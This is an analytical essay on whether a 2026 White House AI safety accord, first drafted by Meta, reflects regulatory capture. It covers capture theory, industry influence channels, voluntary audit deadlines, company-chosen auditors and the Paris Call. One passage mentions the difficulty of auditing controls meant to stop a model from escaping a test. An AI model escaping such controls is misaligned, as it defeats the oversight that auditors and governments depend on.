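Zuckerberg had already called Trump in mid-August to raise concerns about a proposed national AI regulator, Constantin (2026) reports in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, citing Politico. By early September the White House was considering two models, both of which the industry would have run. One resembled FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers and is funded by their fees. The other resembled the film industry's voluntary age ratings.

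Regulatory capture has a fairly precise meaning, and a company's name on a draft is not enough to establish it, although these events look like capture to many people.

### What counts as capture

In the classic account, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually seek regulation, whereas most people assumed that governments imposed it to protect the public. He reasoned that a government can do things for industries that they cannot do for themselves, such as paying subsidies, propping up prices and keeping out competitors. One of his examples was the board that regulated American airlines, which had not allowed any new major carrier to start since the board's creation in 1938.

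In AI, Stigler's kind of capture might take the form of a licence so expensive that only the largest companies could get one. The accord creates no such barrier. If it is a case of capture, it is the kind that Daniel Carpenter and David Moss call "corrosive" in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), in which firms use their influence to weaken or remove rules.

Carpenter and Moss think people allege capture far too easily, often just because a policy suits an industry. They ask anyone making the charge to show three things.

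1. What the public interest required, in enough detail that somebody else could dispute it.
2. That policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's.
3. That the industry intended this and acted to bring it about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the change.

The third requirement distinguishes capture from agreement. If a president already opposes regulation, an industry that also opposes it will get what it wants without capturing anyone.

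Capture also differs from consultation. Officials have to talk to AI companies because the companies know things about their models that nobody else does. In an ordinary consultation, officials set the question, hear from people with conflicting interests and record what each asked for. The drafting of the European code came reasonably close to this, since independent experts led it and others had a year to comment. The accord went from a dinner conversation to signatures in about a week, leaving anyone outside a small circle very little time to object.

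### How AI companies influence policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked 17 experts on AI policy how the industry might capture American regulation, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, to weak regulation, or to rules that favoured some goals at the expense of others. They mentioned these channels of influence most often:

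| Channel | What it involves | Interviews that mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying and similar direct efforts to persuade | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers, for example through funding | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what policymakers learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Benefiting from officials' respect for the industry and its leaders | 7 |
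| Media capture | Influencing how journalists cover AI | 7 |

The figures measure how often experts raised each channel, not how much each one changes policy. The sample was also small, at seventeen people, and Wei and colleagues had asked them specifically about capture. Still, the experts' most common answer describes what happened in September 2026 quite well. Once Zuckerberg's draft was circulating, executives and officials discussed how to word four layers of company controls instead of whether a public body should be able to block a model.

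Zuckerberg's status probably helped too. He sat beside the Speaker of the House at a state dinner, and few people who want stricter AI laws get that kind of access.

### Does the drafting prove capture?

The reports establish that a company bound by the accord wrote the first version, and that its chief executive had good access to the president. They also suggest a motive, since Zuckerberg had objected to a regulator and, according to *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), had distanced Meta from calls to slow AI development.

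This meets much of Carpenter and Moss's third requirement, but it does not establish cause. Trump had opposed new AI rules long before the state dinner. His officials helped shape the text, and both models they were considering in early September already left the industry in charge. The administration might well have settled for a voluntary pledge even if Zuckerberg had not attended.

The second requirement is also hard to meet. A national regulator was only a proposal, so the government didn't abandon an existing rule. Constantin sees a pattern in which proposals for binding review come back as voluntary ones after companies talk to officials. The June order on testing partly fits, because the signed version gives the government much less time with a new model than the first draft did. But the same pattern would also appear if officials tended to write ambitious drafts and the president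 tended to reject them.

Experts disagreed about whether the accord served the public interest. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that it balanced regulation with room for innovation. Alex Pascal, who runs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, said only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Someone alleging capture could adopt and defend Pascal's view as the standard for the public interest, which is all that Carpenter and Moss require on this point.

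This evidence clearly shows agenda-setting in the accord but does not prove capture. The August phone call matters more than who wrote the text. People usually write their own promises, and a company does nothing sinister by drafting a pledge that adds to what the law requires. The pledge becomes a problem if it replaces a law the public would otherwise have had, so the best evidence of capture would be a record of why the White House lost interest in a regulator.

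The participants disagreed about whether the accord should replace other measures. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Basu took this to mean that Sacks thought the job was done. Amodei called the accord only "a start", and Zuckerberg told reporters that it was not "the only thing that we will ever do".

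Carpenter and Moss also distinguish between strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, and weak capture, which leaves it better off than no regulation would but less protected than it should be. If the accord is a product of capture, it is probably the weak kind, provided that it leads at least one careless company to hire an auditor it would not otherwise have hired.

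### The December deadlines

In October Trump set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It soon told AI companies to report incidents, and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. On 3 December it met the six signatories and agreed the dates that the accord had lacked. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

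| What each company has committed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Take on an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Make public a dated roadmap for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check that it is complying | 31 January 2027 |

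The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The commitments also remain voluntary, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as "nonbinding". According to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026), the White House wrote that the companies "will aim" to meet the commitments. Faisal adds that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the new controls are supposed to monitor.

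Dates make a pledge riskier to break because they make a breach easier to identify. In October a signatory without an auditor could say that it was still looking, but if it still has none on 1 January, it will have broken a promise. The Seoul commitments give some reason to expect an effect, since several companies published their first safety frameworks around that deadline, but also reason for caution, because many of the frameworks were vague.

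The dates help outsiders only if outsiders can find out whether companies met the deadlines. Of the five commitments, only the roadmap requires a public announcement. A company could form its team, hire its auditor and hold its board meeting, or fail to do so, without telling the public.

A company that misses a date may face a penalty, though this is uncertain. The administration had already used export controls to take Anthropic's newest models off the market in June, and one of the task force's vice chairs is Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic. A company on bad terms with these officials would have more reason to meet a deadline than a better-connected one, which might risk missing it. The threat is therefore not necessarily greatest for the least careful company.

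It is also unclear what signatories have gained that other companies lack. They took part in the meeting that set the dates, but Faisal reports that the task force will now communicate with them through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that also includes Microsoft and Amazon. Signing had not ended Anthropic's exclusion from military work. The administration gained a group of companies that will back it in public. On the day of the meeting, the six joined the White House in saying that recent advances in AI posed no immediate, widespread threat to existing encryption.

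### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

The external auditor could do more than any other part of the accord to make it a costly signal. In the earlier example of government testing, a test cost a careful company 2 on average and a careless one 12, so only the careful company would agree to it for a benefit worth 5.

The same figures would apply under a strict auditor, but a company that signed the accord can choose its auditor. Suppose a lenient auditor finds only a tenth as much as a strict one. The average cost falls to 0.2 for the careful company and 1.2 for the careless one, so both sign. Choosing the lenient auditor saves the careless company 10.8 and the careful company only 1.8, so companies with the most to hide have the strongest reason to look for a lenient auditor.

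Letting companies choose their auditors can also make audits more informative. If customers and officials know which auditors are strict, and trust only the companies that hire them, the careful company will pay 2 for a strict auditor and the careless one will not pay 12. People could then learn much more about a company from its auditor's name than from the fact that it had an auditor. METR, whose October review of Anthropic was quite critical, is starting to gain a reputation for strictness. But this can only work if companies publish their auditors' names and enough about the terms of the audit to show that it was real.

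In *Both eyes open* (2023), Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han model a market in which governments set safety targets and AI companies hire private regulators to show that they meet them. Their main warning is that if governments pay these regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch, the policy can backfire, because companies learn to adjust their behaviour to how hard their regulator looks.

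An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a thorough inspection costs the regulator 2 and the bounty for catching a violator is 10. Companies that know their regulator is thorough behave safely, so it catches nobody and loses 2, while a lazy regulator loses nothing. Before long, no regulator has a reason to be thorough, and companies can be as reckless as they like.

Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives", under which the government pays every regulator unless it finds that the regulator missed something it should have caught. If the payment is 5, a thorough regulator keeps 3 after costs. A lazy regulator whose clients are all unsafe keeps 5 only if the government doesn't discover what the regulator missed. Thorough regulators therefore earn more on average if the government discovers more than 40% of these failures.

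The accord has no equivalent of either scheme. Each company hires its own auditor, which presumably wants to be hired again, and the government has not said that it will check the auditors' work. Some failures will still become public, as they did at Hugging Face, and an auditor that had just approved the controls involved would look foolish. The risk of that may keep a well-known auditor honest, but it would worry a new firm with one large client less.

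The best evidence on this problem comes from India. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report on a two-year experiment in the state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Under this system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, when 59% actually did.

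The researchers changed how auditing worked for a randomly chosen group of plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants then polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell which mattered most.

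The accord has none of these features, and AI controls are also harder to audit than chimney emissions. The researchers in Gujarat could catch a false reading by measuring the same chimney again. Nobody has a comparably simple way to check whether a company's controls would stop a model from escaping a test, so even an honest auditor might approve controls that later failed. Auditors can also certify that a company has a management system without learning whether it achieves anything, as the chemical industry found with Responsible Care.

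Deutscher mentions one attempt at a common standard for AI audits, which the start-up AIUC published in 2025 with advice from several prominent AI companies and more than 250 executives at large firms. The signatories have also agreed to meet regularly to develop their own safety standards. If auditors use these, the industry will have chosen both its auditors and much of what they check.

### The Paris Call

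On 9 November 2026, between the signing of the accord and the December deadlines, six countries and ten companies signed another voluntary agreement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. France and Canada signed, but the United States and China did not. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the agreement includes outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but no deadlines or common limits on risk.

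Five large developers faced a choice about the accord, the Paris Call and the European code within about 16 months, and they chose differently.

| | European code (2025) | White House accord (September 2026) | Paris Call (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| Microsoft | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
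| Meta | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign |

Whether a company signs seems to depend at least as much on who is asking and who wrote the terms as on its general willingness to cooperate. OpenAI and Anthropic signed more than one agreement, which is consistent with a general willingness to cooperate. But Google and Microsoft made opposite choices within six weeks of each other, and the autumn's events do not suggest that either had become more cooperative than the other. Meta joined only the agreement that its own chief executive had drafted.

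Politics may explain some of the difference. A company that wanted to please the White House had little reason to join an agreement the US government had stayed out of, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft joined anyway.

The promise to share alerts could hurt companies more than most of the accord's other terms, because a company with many serious incidents would have to report many of them. OpenAI and Anthropic signed even though their experience that summer gave them reason to expect such reports to be embarrassing. But they had already disclosed their worst known incidents, and California's law required them to report some future ones to the state, so they were giving up less than a company that had kept its failures private.
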